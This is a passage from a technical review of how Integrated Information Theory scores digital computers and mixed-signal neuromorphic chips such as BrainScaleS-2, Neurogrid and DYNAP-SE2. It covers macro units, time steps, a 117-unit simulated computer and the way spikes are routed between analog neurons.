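### Dividing voltage and time

The crude model treated a capacitor as charged or empty, although a real one can hold any voltage between its limits. IIT can't use such a voltage directly, because Marshall and colleagues allow every unit exactly two states, at every grain. They argue that a third state in the smallest units would need some finer mechanism to tell it apart from the others, and that extra states in larger units would bring in causal power that belongs to the parts inside. An analyst also can't treat each voltage level as its own on/off unit, because units must be separately settable and a capacitor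 can't be set above 0.8 volts and below 0.5 volts at once. On this reading, a voltage is a macro unit made of something smaller, and it needs a threshold that splits its range into two states.

The choice of states and time step can change the result a great deal. Suppose a neuron needs ten input spikes to fire and has no leak. If it is described only as firing or silent, the silent state covers ten levels of charge, from zero to nine spikes' worth, and one more spike makes it fire only from the highest level. The theory's procedure gives equal weight to all the detailed states behind a macro state, so a single input spike appears to raise the chance of firing from zero to 10%. The connection looks weak and noisy, even though the circuit is perfectly predictable. With a time step long enough for ten spikes to arrive, the same connection looks strong.

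In principle the analyst does not choose. The correct dividing line and time step are those that give the highest φs. But the number of ways to define a macro unit's on and off states grows extremely fast. For n on/off parts observed over t steps it is

2^(2^(nt)) − 2

This gives 14 definitions for two parts and one step, 65,534 for four parts and one step, and about 10⁷⁷ for four parts and two steps. Someone analysing a real chip would have to pick thresholds by judgement, and could then compare only the grains on the list.

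Research on brain recordings, which are also continuous and noisy, shows how much such judgements can matter. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, began with a simulation of two continuous signals that affected each other after a delay of ten time steps. They divided each signal into "on" and "off" at its median and computed the older Φ at many timescales, using two methods. The first compared the current state with the state one timescale later, and the second first averaged the voltage over bins of that length. Both methods found the highest Φ at ten steps, the true delay. When the delay varied between nine and eleven steps, the peak stayed at ten, but with the first method its height fell from about 0.13 to 0.025.

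They then applied both methods to recordings from the brains of 13 fruit flies. On the same data, Φ was higher at short time steps when they compared states across a gap, and higher at long ones when they averaged first. The ratio of Φ in waking flies to Φ in anaesthetised ones peaked at about 5 milliseconds with the first method but had no such peak with the second. These tables came from observation instead of intervention and covered only two recording sites at a time, so the brain's grain could not have been established from them in any case. A chip allows much better access, but researchers must still choose how to bin time. Splitting at the median would also be a poor choice for a neuron circuit that seldom fires, because the threshold would fall within its resting fluctuations instead of between rest and spike.

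Another option is to change the measure. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, pointed out that the version of Φ then in use applied only to discrete-state systems whose next state depends on the present one alone, and that such systems are unusual in biology. They proposed two measures that work on recorded time series. These are easier to apply to a continuous voltage, but they involve no interventions, so a high value on a chip would not show that the chip has a high φs.

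The time step that maximises integrated information may differ between a brain and a chip. Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the brain's units are minicolumns, which are narrow columns of neurons in the cortex, the time step might be around 30 milliseconds, close to the interval within which people perceive separate stimuli as simultaneous. BrainScaleS neurons run much faster than biological ones, so the corresponding step there would be about 3 to 30 microseconds if the same organisation maximised integrated information. This estimate only rescales a guess about the brain. Marshall and colleagues tested their framework on simulated networks of at most eight parts, with every transition probability known. For real systems, where the full set of probabilities is unknown, they offer the framework as a guide to which units are worth considering, and applying it requires many assumptions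 and approximations.

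## What the same network scores when a digital computer simulates it

IIT's proponents first argued, without calculating a computer's score, that it would be low. In their 2015 article *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch only suspected that a computer's transistors would form many tiny complexes and no large one.

Tononi and Koch's reason was the small fan-in and fan-out of digital circuits. Fan-in is the number of inputs a gate receives, and fan-out is the number of other gates its output drives. Both are usually a handful, whereas a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. Within one clock tick, a gate can affect only the few gates wired to it, so they expected causal power to peak at this very fast time scale. Under the exclusion postulate, a small cluster of gates with high causal power at that scale would rule out any larger, slower system that contained it.

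The article gives an example of such a break-up in a system that is not a computer. Five small groups of units influence one another, so the whole system has some integrated information, with a Φ of 0.03 under the theory's third version. Each group alone has a higher Φ, 0.19, so the five groups are complexes and the whole is not. The article gives no numbers for computers, only a picture of a supercomputer beside a micrograph of four transistors.

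Other statements of the claim are not always this cautious. The article's own abstract says that IIT implies digital computers would experience "next to nothing". A critical essay, *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says the verdict holds for any program, even a flawless simulation of a human brain. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends IIT, says only that a computer would "likely" break down into many parts, whatever its software.

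Small fan-in alone does not show that a computer breaks up into smaller complexes. In the six-unit ring described earlier, every unit has one input and one output, yet the ring is a single complex. Gates with few inputs can also combine into larger units with many, as in the network of 55 NOR gates that scored highest when its gates were grouped into five majority voters. Whether a computer breaks up therefore depends on how its gates are arranged, and finding out requires a calculation for that particular machine.

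### A four-unit network and a 117-unit computer

Albantakis and colleagues had already shown that systems with the same function can differ under IIT. They compared three deterministic systems that could each control a tollbooth gate that opens after eight valid coins. All three have the same diagram of transitions between overall states, but their cause–effect structures differ. None of them was a general-purpose computer simulating another system.

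Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, supplied that case in December 2024 and revised the paper in March 2025. Tononi and Koch are among its authors. The network to be simulated, called the target, has four on/off units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 on/off units and a stored program, and its layout resembles a von Neumann machine. Marshall and colleagues describe how it works:

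1. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation.
2. The program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, combines the simulated state with the table to find the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the result until a signal from the clock lets the data registers change.

For example, if P is on and the other three are off, the multiplexer selects the entries for that state, and they become the new contents of the data registers. Each transition takes eight updates, and the simulated state doesn't change until the last one is complete. Reading the four data registers once per cycle gives the same sequence of states as the target, for as long as the two systems run.

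| | Target | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per transition | 1 | 8 |
| Is the whole a complex? | Yes | No, its φs is 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for a system of four units | At most 6 in each complex |

Two neurons that copy each other without error have a Φ of 4 ibits by the formula derived earlier, so no fragment of the computer has a Φ much higher than that pair's. The 24 values cannot be added together, because IIT treats each complex as a separate entity. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer breaks up this way whatever state it is in.

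### Where the computer comes apart

A complex must be strongly connected, and this rule and the computer's layout together suggest where integration fails. The part-by-part account that follows is an inference.

The simplest case is the clock, which consists of a basic timer and frequency dividers that turn a fast rhythm into slower ones. The clock controls when the data registers change, but in a conventional design nothing in the registers affects the clock, so no complex can include both. This alone gives the whole computer a φs of zero.

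The program also influences the data registers without being influenced in return. Its bits determine what the multiplexer passes on, but the simulation never rewrites them. A complete table for four deterministic units has 16 rows of four entries, or 64 bits, so storing it would take more than half of the computer's units.

A real physical loop remains, running from the data registers through the multiplexer and the buffers and back. Most of the time, though, the clock keeps the registers closed, and each register keeps its value whatever the buffers contain. Cutting the connections from the buffers to the registers would then make no difference, so the loop has a φs of zero, as the resting neuron circuit did when its reset had nothing to empty.

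Timing cannot be the full explanation, because the clock closes the loop once per cycle. Marshall and colleagues emphasise bottlenecks, and the multiplexer is the obvious one here. When a narrow path joins two large groups of units, a cut across it severs many possible connections but few real ones. The search for the minimum partition favours such cuts, and the loss is small however active the two groups are. A small, tightly connected cluster on one side can then easily have a higher φs than any set that spans the bottleneck.

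A whole machine scores zero if even one component has no return connection, so the computer's zero does not rule out a large, richly structured complex inside it. The stronger evidence is that the search within the computer found no such complex. Checking every subset would have been infeasible, since 117 units have about 10³⁵ of them. According to Marshall and colleagues, the bottlenecks that break up the computer also made the analysis tractable.

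### Changing the program

The researchers then replaced the target with another four-unit network, W, X, Y and Z, which follows Rule 110. Under this rule, each cell in a row of on/off cells has a next state that depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The cell will be off if all three are off, all three are on, or only the left neighbour is on. Otherwise it will be on. Wolfram Science, the online version of Stephen Wolfram's book on simple programs, describes Rule 110 as universal, meaning it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. That requires a row of unlimited length, so the four-unit network is not universal.

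The new target, Rule 110, had a substantially different cause–effect structure from the first. The computer simulated both targets equally faithfully, but its own structures remained simple and much the same.

This is because loading a new program into a stored-program computer changes the contents of some memory units but not the wiring. The computer's transition table already covers every possible content of its memory, so the table is the same for both programs and only the starting state differs. Building a different target requires different connections, which changes the target's transition table.

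In the first simulation, the computer has the same function as its target but a different structure. When the computer runs the second program, its function changes but its structure stays similar. Findlay and colleagues conclude that the structural mismatch between the computer and its target does not depend on what the target does. Two small targets cannot establish this for every function, so the argument relies on the computer's wiring, which doesn't change with the program.

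### Describing the computer at a larger grain

An analyst could describe the computer as four large units, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, with everything else hidden inside them, and count eight updates as one time step. The four units would then follow the target's transition table. If IIT accepted this description, the computer would have the target's φs and Φ at that grain, and Chalmers would be right to suggest that a computer might score better at a coarser level.

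Marshall and colleagues say that the computer also fails to reproduce the target's structure at larger grains, both because the groups of parts that qualify as units do not correspond to the simulated functions and because the bottlenecks rule out a complex with high Φ. Units may not share parts, so only one of the four large units can include the multiplexer, which each of them needs to determine its next state.

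This conclusion depends more on the details of the theory than the conclusion about single units does. Someone who rejects the rule against sharing would have no obvious reason to reject the description in which the computer matches the target. The conclusion also depends more on argument than on search, because there are far too many ways to define large units from 117 parts to try them all.

### From the small computer to all computers

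The experiment needs only one example to prove its central point. Given IIT's formulas, two systems can go through the same states and have different cause–effect structures. The abstract by Findlay and colleagues is careful about what this means for people. It says that a computer could possibly simulate our behaviour, perhaps even by simulating our neurons, without replicating our experience. Marshall and colleagues go further and conclude that standard digital architectures do not support a high-Φ complex, however sophisticated their functions. That conclusion requires several more steps:

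| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The 117-unit computer has only small complexes | Calculated |
| A larger computer of the same design can simulate any finite target | Follows from the design |
| The larger computer also has only small complexes | Argued from the architecture |
| Larger grains do not change the result | Argued from the architecture and the rules for macro units |
| Working computers are similar in the ways that matter | Untested |

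The second step is sound in principle, but the argument no longer describes real machines. A computer that looks up every transition in a full table needs n × 2ⁿ bits for a deterministic target with n units. That is 64 bits for four units, about 21 million for twenty, and more than 10³² for a hundred. A laptop that simulates a few hundred neurons cannot work this way and instead calculates each new voltage with arithmetic circuits, which the small computer lacks.

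For the third step, Marshall and colleagues argue that the features that break up the small computer persist at any size. This is plausible for the parts of a larger machine that only pass signals forward, such as adders. But a processor also has control circuits with many feedback loops, and these could form complexes with a Φ well above 6. Those complexes would probably still be tiny compared with a brain, but a calculation on a machine without such circuits cannot set an upper limit on Φ for a machine that has them.

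Working computers also break the one-way pattern in places. Programs routinely write to the memory that holds programs, and many processors slow down their own clocks when they get hot. Such return connections might give the whole machine a nonzero φs. The case against a large complex would then depend on how weak the connections are or how narrow the paths are, which someone would have to calculate.

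The largest gap in the analysis is parallel processors. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to von Neumann-style machines, whose implementation is modular. A graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units and does not send everything through one multiplexer. Its units still share a clock, memory channels and a scheduler, so it may well break up into smaller systems too, but this is inferred from its layout.

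SpiNNaker raises the question more directly, because its processor cores exchange spikes much as groups of neurons do. Under the rule against sharing, the model neurons on one core can't all be units of one complex, but the cores might qualify as units. If the cores formed a complex, its structure would reflect the arrangement of cores and packets more than the simulated network's connections. Such a machine could have a higher Φ than the 117-unit computer and still lack the structure of the brain it simulated.

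### The comparison still to be made

Marshall and colleagues next propose replacing the stored-program computer with a model of a neuromorphic one. They would program it to reproduce a simple target's behaviour, find its complexes at every grain, and compare its cause–effect structure with the target's. They name BrainScaleS as a platform for such simulations. The comparison would ignore unit labels, so two structures could count as identical even if the unit labelled P in one machine corresponded to the unit labelled S in the other.

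They list three possible outcomes. The neuromorphic computer might have no meaningful structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that corresponds to the target's. In the second case, the chip would have a high Φ, but according to IIT its experience would be unrelated to the network it was running.

A fair test has to describe both machines in equal detail. In the first experiment, the target's four units were assumed to be elementary, while the computer was divided into gates and registers. A physical version of the target would also be made of transistors, and its high Φ would count only if each of the four units passed the theory's test for macro units. Treating each neuron circuit on a chip as a single unit from the start, while dividing the computer into gates, would bias the comparison toward the chip. The chip's description also has to include the digital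 circuits that carry spikes and store settings, since the computer's description included its clock and program.

The target network must also be noisy, because under the 2025 revision of the theory a fully deterministic network would score zero even when built directly. Both machines would then have to reproduce the network's probabilities, not just one sequence of states.

For a four-neuron network, it is not known whether the four neuron circuits, together with the synapse and wiring circuits that the theory allows to be assigned to each, have a higher φs than every set of parts that overlaps them. In the 117-unit computer, the four data registers could not meet this condition because they all depended on one multiplexer. On a mixed-signal chip, the shared circuits that carry spikes could cause the same problem.

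## Neurons built as dedicated analog circuits

A chip can contain a complex of neurons only if its neuron circuits qualify as units, however well they are connected. Three families of mixed-signal systems give each model neuron its own circuitry: BrainScaleS from Heidelberg University, Neurogrid from Stanford, and the DYNAP chips from Zurich. They differ in how much of that circuitry is actually used by only one neuron, and in whether any current flows directly between neurons.

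### From an equation to a circuit

The simple spiking neuron model introduced earlier is called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) gives its equation for a prototype of BrainScaleS-2, the second generation of the Heidelberg system:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + I

V is the membrane voltage and dV/dt is its rate of change. C is the membrane capacitance, E is the resting voltage, and I is the current from the synapses. The leak conductance g determines how strongly V returns to E. After a spike, V stays at its reset value for a short refractory period.

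The equation keeps account of electric charge. A capacitor holds a charge of C × V, so the left side is the rate at which its charge grows. Charge can grow only if current flows in, and the right side lists the currents. An engineer therefore needs a capacitor and a source of current for each term. Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, describe the BrainScaleS-2 neuron in this way, block by block:

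| Part of the model | Component |
|---|---|
| Membrane voltage, V | Voltage across a capacitor |
| Leak, −g × (V − E) | Amplifier whose output current is proportional to the difference between V and E |
| Synaptic current, I | Synapse circuits that feed a common line |
| Threshold | Comparator, a circuit that switches when V passes a set voltage |
| Reset | Switch that holds the capacitor at the reset voltage |

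The synaptic currents add up without a separate circuit because they meet on a shared wire. Each synapse puts short pulses of current onto this wire, where the charge accumulates and then drains away. An amplifier converts the wire's voltage into the current I that reaches the membrane capacitor.

The largest setting of that capacitor is about 2.47 picofarads. With a leak of 0.247 microsiemens, the time constant C/g is 10 microseconds, so a voltage above rest loses 63% of its excess in that time. If one input spike produces a current that starts at 0.1 microamperes and fades with a time constant of 1 microsecond, the voltage rises by about 31 millivolts before the leak pulls it back. Ten such spikes arriving together would reach a threshold 0.3 volts above rest. These values all lie within the ranges Billaudelle and colleagues measured.

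Some analog designs share circuits among neurons. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* (Thakur, Molin and colleagues, 2018) describes a chip from Johns Hopkins University with 2,040 neurons that share one synapse circuit and one comparator. Each neuron keeps its voltage on its own capacitor. When a spike arrives, the chip copies the target neuron's voltage to the shared circuit, applies the input, checks the threshold and writes the new voltage back. This is an analog version of the von Neumann pattern, with capacitors as the memory. Under the rule that units in a complex cannot share parts, at most one of the 2,040 neurons could include the comparator.

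A circuit's physical likeness to a neuron also does not affect its φs, which in IIT depends only on transition probabilities. Frenkel, Bol and Indiveri (2023), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Approaches for the Design of Neuromorphic Processing Systems*, explain that in transistors carrying very small currents, as in Neurogrid and DYNAP, electrons move by diffusion, as ions do in the channels of a membrane. In BrainScaleS, which uses larger currents, electrons drift in an electric field, so its designers imitate the neuron's equation rather than its ion channels. Two circuits with the same table of transition probabilities have the same φs, whether their electrons diffuse or drift.

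### Feedback inside one neuron

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron stores little besides its voltage. BrainScaleS-2 neurons can also run the adaptive exponential model, known as AdEx, which adds a second variable, w:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + g × Δ × exp((V − V_T)/Δ) − w + I

τ × dw/dt = a × (V − E) − w

The exponential term is a current that grows rapidly as V passes a soft threshold, V_T, and Δ sets how sharply it grows. This current raises the voltage, which increases the current further and produces the sharp upstroke of a spike. The adaptation current w usually makes the neuron less excitable after activity. It follows the voltage with strength a and a delay set by τ, and jumps by a fixed amount at every spike. Billaudelle and colleagues represent w as the voltage of a second capacitor.

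An experimenter can also set that capacitor, which forms a loop with the membrane that doesn't depend on spikes. In the crude model of a resting neuron, cutting the loop through the reset changed nothing, because its capacitor was already empty. With adaptation, however, w responds to every change in V, and V to every change in w, unless a is zero. Replacing w with noise would therefore disturb even a resting neuron. This suggests a stronger case for treating a silent BrainScaleS-2 neuron as a unit when adaptation is switched on than for treating the simpler circuit as one. This is an inference from the equations, and the pair of capacitors would still need a higher φs than the membrane capacitor alone. Whether it has one depends on the size of a.

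Users can disconnect the adaptation current and the exponential term with digital settings, which reduces AdEx to the simpler model. The same circuit might therefore qualify as a unit in some experiments but not in others.

Neurogrid's neurons also contain loops that work between spikes. Stanford University's *The Core* describes four "gating variables" in each neuron, which imitate populations of ion channels. They respond to the voltage of the dendrite, the compartment that receives input, and change conductances that act back on the neuron's voltage. By contrast, *DYNAP-SE2* (Richter, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an adaptation current fed only by the neuron's own spikes. This loop stops when the neuron stops spiking, so it is harder to justify treating a resting DYNAP-SE2 neuron as a unit.

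DYNAP-SE2 also has a slower homeostatic loop, in which a circuit estimates the neuron's firing rate and gradually adjusts its gain to bring the rate towards a target. In one measurement this took about 15 minutes. Spikes can be as short as a few nanoseconds, and the refractory period can last more than a second. Under IIT a unit has a single time step, so the effects of these loops can't simply be added together. The gain is practically constant over a step of one millisecond, while a step of several minutes averages out the individual spikes.

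The reset involves shared hardware. When a DYNAP-SE2 neuron reaches threshold, it sends a request to the digital encoder that turns spikes into packets. The neuron discharges only after the encoder acknowledges the request. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) describes a related arrangement, in which digital circuits latch the spikes, choose among simultaneous spikes from a group of neurons, and time the refractory period.

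The earlier sketch of a neuron as a closed loop of capacitor, detector and switch leaves out the encoder. If many neurons wait for the same encoder, only one of them can include it. Whether that disqualifies the others depends on how much of their integration depends on the reset. A neuron with strong adaptation or gating loops has other sources of integration, while a plain integrate-and-fire neuron has very little besides the reset.

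The charge on a BrainScaleS-2 synaptic line affects the membrane, but the membrane does not change the charge on the line, so a synapse circuit can't be one of the mutually dependent parts that make the neuron a unit. It can still count as a background part assigned to that neuron, because it serves only that neuron. The same holds for the digital memory that stores each synapse's strength, or weight, as long as the weights stay fixed.

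### BrainScaleS: joined circuits and plasticity processors

The first BrainScaleS generation used uncut silicon wafers, 20 centimetres across. According to *Accelerated Physical Emulation of Bayesian Inference in Spiking Neural Networks*, each wafer held 384 chips, with 512 neuron circuits per chip and 220 synapse circuits per neuron circuit. That makes nearly 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses per wafer, running about 10,000 times faster than biology. Users could combine circuits to build neurons with more inputs, up to about 14,000 synapses per neuron according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). A neuron of that size takes 64 circuits, so only eight would fit on a chip.

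A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits, each with 256 synapse circuits, for a total of 131,072 synapses. It typically runs a thousand times faster than biology. Users can tune each neuron individually through its 24 analog settings. Each neuron circuit occupies about 2,575 square micrometres. All 512 cover roughly 4% of the 4 by 8 millimetre chip, so describing the chip as a network of 512 neurons leaves out most of its area.

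BrainScaleS-2 has resistors and switches between neuron circuits, so users can join several circuits into one neuron with separate compartments. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a chain of four compartments. An input to the first compartment produced a voltage pulse that became smaller and broader as it travelled down the chain. An input to the second produced a smaller initial pulse, because current escaped to two neighbours instead of one.

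The current through a resistor depends on the difference between the voltages at its ends, so each compartment affects the other directly, in both directions at once, without a digital packet. This is the clearest case of continuous coupling between neuron circuits in any of the three families. The coupling doesn't automatically make the compartments a single entity, as a crude on/off model of two of them shows. In both cases below, each compartment is on with probability 0.9 if both were on at the previous step and 0.1 if neither was, and both are now on.

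| Influence on a compartment | Probability of coming on if only it was on | Probability if only its neighbour was on | φs of the pair | φs of each compartment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own state and neighbour's count equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Own state counts three times as much | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

With strong coupling, the pair has higher φs than either compartment alone and is the complex. With weak coupling, each compartment's causal power is mostly over itself, and the two form separate complexes. These values use the 2023 formulas without the later limit on φs. Users can adjust the conductance between compartments on the chip, so in principle they could move the same two circuits from one case to the other.

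Separate neurons in a BrainScaleS-2 network do not normally influence each other in this way. According to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), a digital block collects all spikes and sends them to the synapses of the receiving neurons.

The chip also has a second route by which neurons can affect one another: learning. Each chip contains two digital processors, called plasticity processing units, that can change synapses while the network is running. Their loop works as follows:

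1. A sensor in each synapse measures how closely the spikes of the sending neuron and the receiving neuron coincide in time.
2. An analog-to-digital converter reads these measurements for a whole row of synapses at once.
3. A processor uses them to calculate new weights, following whatever learning rule the user has programmed.
4. The processor writes the new weights into the synapses, and they alter the neurons' later activity.

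Schreiber (2020), in *Accelerated neuromorphic cybernetics*, describes this as a control loop in which the processor adjusts the network's parameters and reads the result through the converter. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) adds that the processors can modify the neurons' settings as well as the weights.

The loop matters for IIT because it gives the weights a cause within the chip. Each synapse stores a six-bit weight and a six-bit address, or nearly 1.6 million bits per chip. In an experiment with fixed weights, these bits influence the neurons but nothing influences the bits, as with the program registers in the 117-unit computer. A running plasticity program can let the neurons influence the bits in turn, which joins neurons, synapses and processor into one strongly connected system.

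However, each processor handles half the chip, or 65,536 synapses, and all of their return influence has to pass through it. This is the same kind of bottleneck that broke up the small computer, so the loop could raise φs for the whole above zero without producing a large complex.

In an experiment by Pehle and colleagues, a virtual bee wanders away from its nest, finds food and returns by keeping track of its path. BrainScaleS-2 neurons decide where it turns, but the neurons that accumulate the path depend on weight changes made by a conventional processor. The same processor simulates the bee's surroundings and provides its sensory input. A diagram of the model would show memory within the neural network, but on the chip, part of that memory consists of digital weights that the processor rewrites.

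The designers had good reason to move to programmable learning. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) calls the fixed learning rule the first generation's main shortcoming. But the move also affects integration, because a flexible rule on a shared processor concentrates the return influence in one path, while a rule built into every synapse circuit would spread it over thousands.

Researchers can still use BrainScaleS-2 remotely through EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure. Heidelberg University's *BrainScaleS* page describes the wafer system as the previous generation and lists newer systems with 12 connected chips on a board and up to 120 in a rack. A full rack has 61,440 neuron circuits, less than a third of the number on one old wafer.

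### Currents between neighbours in Neurogrid and DYNAP

Neurogrid has far more neurons, with fewer parts in each. Its 16 chips, called Neurocores, each carry a grid of 256 by 256 neurons, for a total of just over a million. Each neuron has two compartments and the four gating variables described above. Four filter circuits receive all of a neuron's input, and each models a whole population of synapses whose effects add up, so individual synapses don't have their own circuits. The connections are stored as entries in digital memory.

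All 65,536 neurons on a Neurocore also share the same 79 settings. Sharing settings does less harm than sharing a comparator or encoder. A common setting acts on every neuron but none of them acts on it, so it would count as a background condition, like a power supply. It doesn't join the neurons together or remove a part that any of them needs for a loop.

Stanford University's *The Board* describes wires in Neurogrid that spread incoming signals between neighbouring neurons in analog form. In the brain, an axon often makes many synapses within a small patch of tissue, so nearby neurons receive much of the same input. Neurogrid imitates this by sending a spike to one place and letting the resulting current spread. With a radius of six neurons, a single digital connection reaches about a hundred neurons, which raises the possible number of synapses from 60 million to six billion.

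The mechanism is a resistive grid. Suppose a row of neurons receives current at one point, and the resistance between neighbours is half the resistance leading into each neuron. The current divides at every junction. One third enters the neuron at the centre, one sixth enters each of its neighbours, and one twelfth enters each of the next two, halving at every step. Lowering the resistance between neighbours spreads the current across a wider patch of neurons.

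DYNAP-SE2 has an optional grid of the same kind. The chip has 1,024 neurons in four cores, and each neuron has 64 synapse circuits and four dendrite circuits. One of the dendrite circuits can connect to the grid. In a demonstration by Richter and colleagues, a spike sent to one neuron raised the voltages of several neurons on either side, with the largest effect in the middle.

Neighbouring neurons don't seem to affect one another through the grid. The grid distributes synaptic current before it reaches the neurons, and the description of DYNAP-SE2 includes no way for a neuron's membrane voltage to affect the grid. Setting one neuron's capacitor to a new voltage would therefore change neither the grid nor the neighbouring neurons. The neurons' voltages rise together only because they share an input.

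Current can flow both ways between the junctions of the grid. Each junction influences its neighbours and responds to them, so the grid is strongly connected, unlike the neurons below it. If any large set of parts on these chips forms a complex without digital packets, the input grid may be a better candidate than the neurons. But a junction has no capacitor designed to hold its state. It would keep a voltage only briefly, on the stray capacitance of its wires, so any integration would probably peak at a very short time step. Nobody has calculated φs for such a grid.

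In other respects, the DYNAP chips are the most local of the three designs. Each core of the original DYNAP-SE has 256 neuron circuits, each with its own memory of 64 addresses that determine which spikes it accepts, according to *Synaptic Integration of Spatiotemporal Features with a Dynamic Neuromorphic Processor* (2020). DYNAP-SE2 keeps this arrangement, with an 11-bit address in every synapse, and adds memory for the destinations of each neuron's own spikes, so a neuron stores both ends of its connections locally. The chip cannot rewrite these addresses by itself, so they influence the neurons without being part of any loop.

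DYNAP-SE2 neurons run at about the speed of biological ones. Each has a main capacitor of 7.72 picofarads and, with the leak at its minimum, can retain a trace of its input for up to five seconds. Setting every neuron and synapse individually would have required about a million parameters, so most settings apply to a whole core. One exception is a switch that turns off a chosen neuron, which would allow a direct test of how a silent neuron differs from a disabled one. However, users can observe the membrane voltage of only one neuron per core at a time.

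Some DYNAP chips have no analog neurons. DYNAP-CNN, from the Zurich company SynSense, is fully digital, so arguments about capacitors and currents in analog neurons do not apply to it.

There is less evidence of current use for these two families than for BrainScaleS. Benjamin was still reporting work on Neurogrid in 2021 (*Neurogrid simulates cortical cell-types, active dendrites, and top-down attention*), but by then some of Neurogrid's designers had built another mixed-signal chip, which *Braindrop* (Neckar, Fok and colleagues, 2019) presents as easier to program. Richter and colleagues presented DYNAP-SE2 in 2023 as a platform for prototypes and basic research.

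### How large a complex these circuits could form

The three designs divide their parts as follows:

| System | Belongs to one neuron | Shared by several neurons | Continuous currents between neuron circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | Membrane and adaptation capacitors, leak, comparator, 256 synapse circuits, 24 analog settings | Spike-handling circuits, two plasticity processors | Optional resistors that join circuits into one larger neuron |
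| Neurogrid | Two compartments, four gating variables, four synapse filters | Settings for each chip, connection memory, spike-handling circuits | Local wires that spread synaptic input |
| DYNAP-SE2 | Main capacitor, four dendrites, 64 synapse circuits, address memory | Most settings, spike encoder and router | Optional grid that spreads synaptic input from one dendrite |

The case for treating each neuron as a unit is reasonable for BrainScaleS-2 and Neurogrid, whose neurons contain continuous feedback between parts that an experimenter could set separately. The case is weaker for DYNAP-SE2, where most of the feedback within a neuron depends on spikes and the reset waits for a shared encoder. All three assessments are based on circuit descriptions. No one has built a transition table for a real neuron circuit and compared the circuit's φs with that of its parts.

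Integration beyond the single neuron is harder to find. The compartments of a BrainScaleS-2 neuron can form a small integrated group, but users build these groups to represent one neuron. If such a group were a complex, no larger network containing it could also be one. Stronger coupling within a neuron could therefore make a large complex less likely.

The grids of Neurogrid and DYNAP-SE2 carry input to the neurons but nothing away from them, so they cannot join neurons into a complex. On BrainScaleS-2, plasticity provides a return path, but that path has a bottleneck at a processor. A large complex of neurons on any of the three systems would therefore depend mainly on the digital packets that carry spikes.

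## Digital spike routing between analog neurons

On all three systems, each neuron has its own circuit, but its spikes reach other neurons over circuitry that many neurons share. This sharing is the most serious problem that IIT itself raises for mixed-signal chips. A complex needs causal paths between its units, and the rules for macro units don't allow several units of one complex to share a path.

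Engineers make neurons share wires because a separate wire for each connection would take up too much space. Connecting each of 1,024 neurons to every other would require more than a million wires. Ten shared wires can carry a number from 0 to 1,023 that identifies any one of the neurons, and a neuron that fires ten times a second needs those wires for only a tiny fraction of the time. Most mixed-signal chips therefore use address-event representation (AER), in which neurons take turns sending spikes as packets that each contain an address.

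### The path of one spike

The details differ between chips, but a spike typically passes through these stages:

1. The neuron's voltage crosses the threshold, and its comparator sends a request.
2. An arbiter, a circuit that admits one request at a time, accepts it. If two neurons fire together, one has to wait.
3. An encoder puts the neuron's address on the shared wires.
4. A router uses stored connection data to find where the packet should go, and forwards a copy to each destination.
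5. At the destination, a decoder converts the address into a pulse on a particular line, or each synapse compares the address with one it has stored.
6. The selected synapse releases a pulse of current into its neuron.

A spike is analog in the sending and receiving neurons, but between them it exists only as a number in digital registers. Those registers may hold another neuron's number a few nanoseconds later.

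The arbiter also creates influences that don't appear in the network diagram, because two neurons with no synapse between them can delay each other's spikes. Suppose two requests arrive in the same time step and electrical noise determines which goes first. The arbiter admits each neuron half the time but never both, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities would give a 25% chance of both. The transition table therefore violates conditional independence. An analyst can fix this by treating the arbiter's choice as a separate two-state unit, but this makes the arbiter part of the causal model.

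### Routing in the three families

The chips differ in which stages handle one spike at a time and where they store the connections:

| Family | One at a time | In parallel | Where the connections are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS | Spikes from neurons that share an output line | Separate lines, and all synapses in a row | Addresses in the synapses, plus routing settings |
| Neurogrid | Packets on each link between chips, and memory look-ups | Different branches of the chip network, and the analog spread of input | Digital memory shared by many neurons |
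| DYNAP | Spikes leaving a core, and packets at each router | Different cores and chips, and all synapses in a core | Memory for each neuron's destinations and each synapse's source |

On the first BrainScaleS wafers, each line carried spikes from up to 64 neurons, and many lines ran side by side. On BrainScaleS-2, all the synapses in a row simultaneously compare a packet's address with their own, so one packet can reach many neurons.

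Neurogrid's 16 chips are connected in a tree. Packets can move along different branches simultaneously, but many neurons share the connection memory. Analog wires spread the input between neighbouring neurons only after the packet has arrived.

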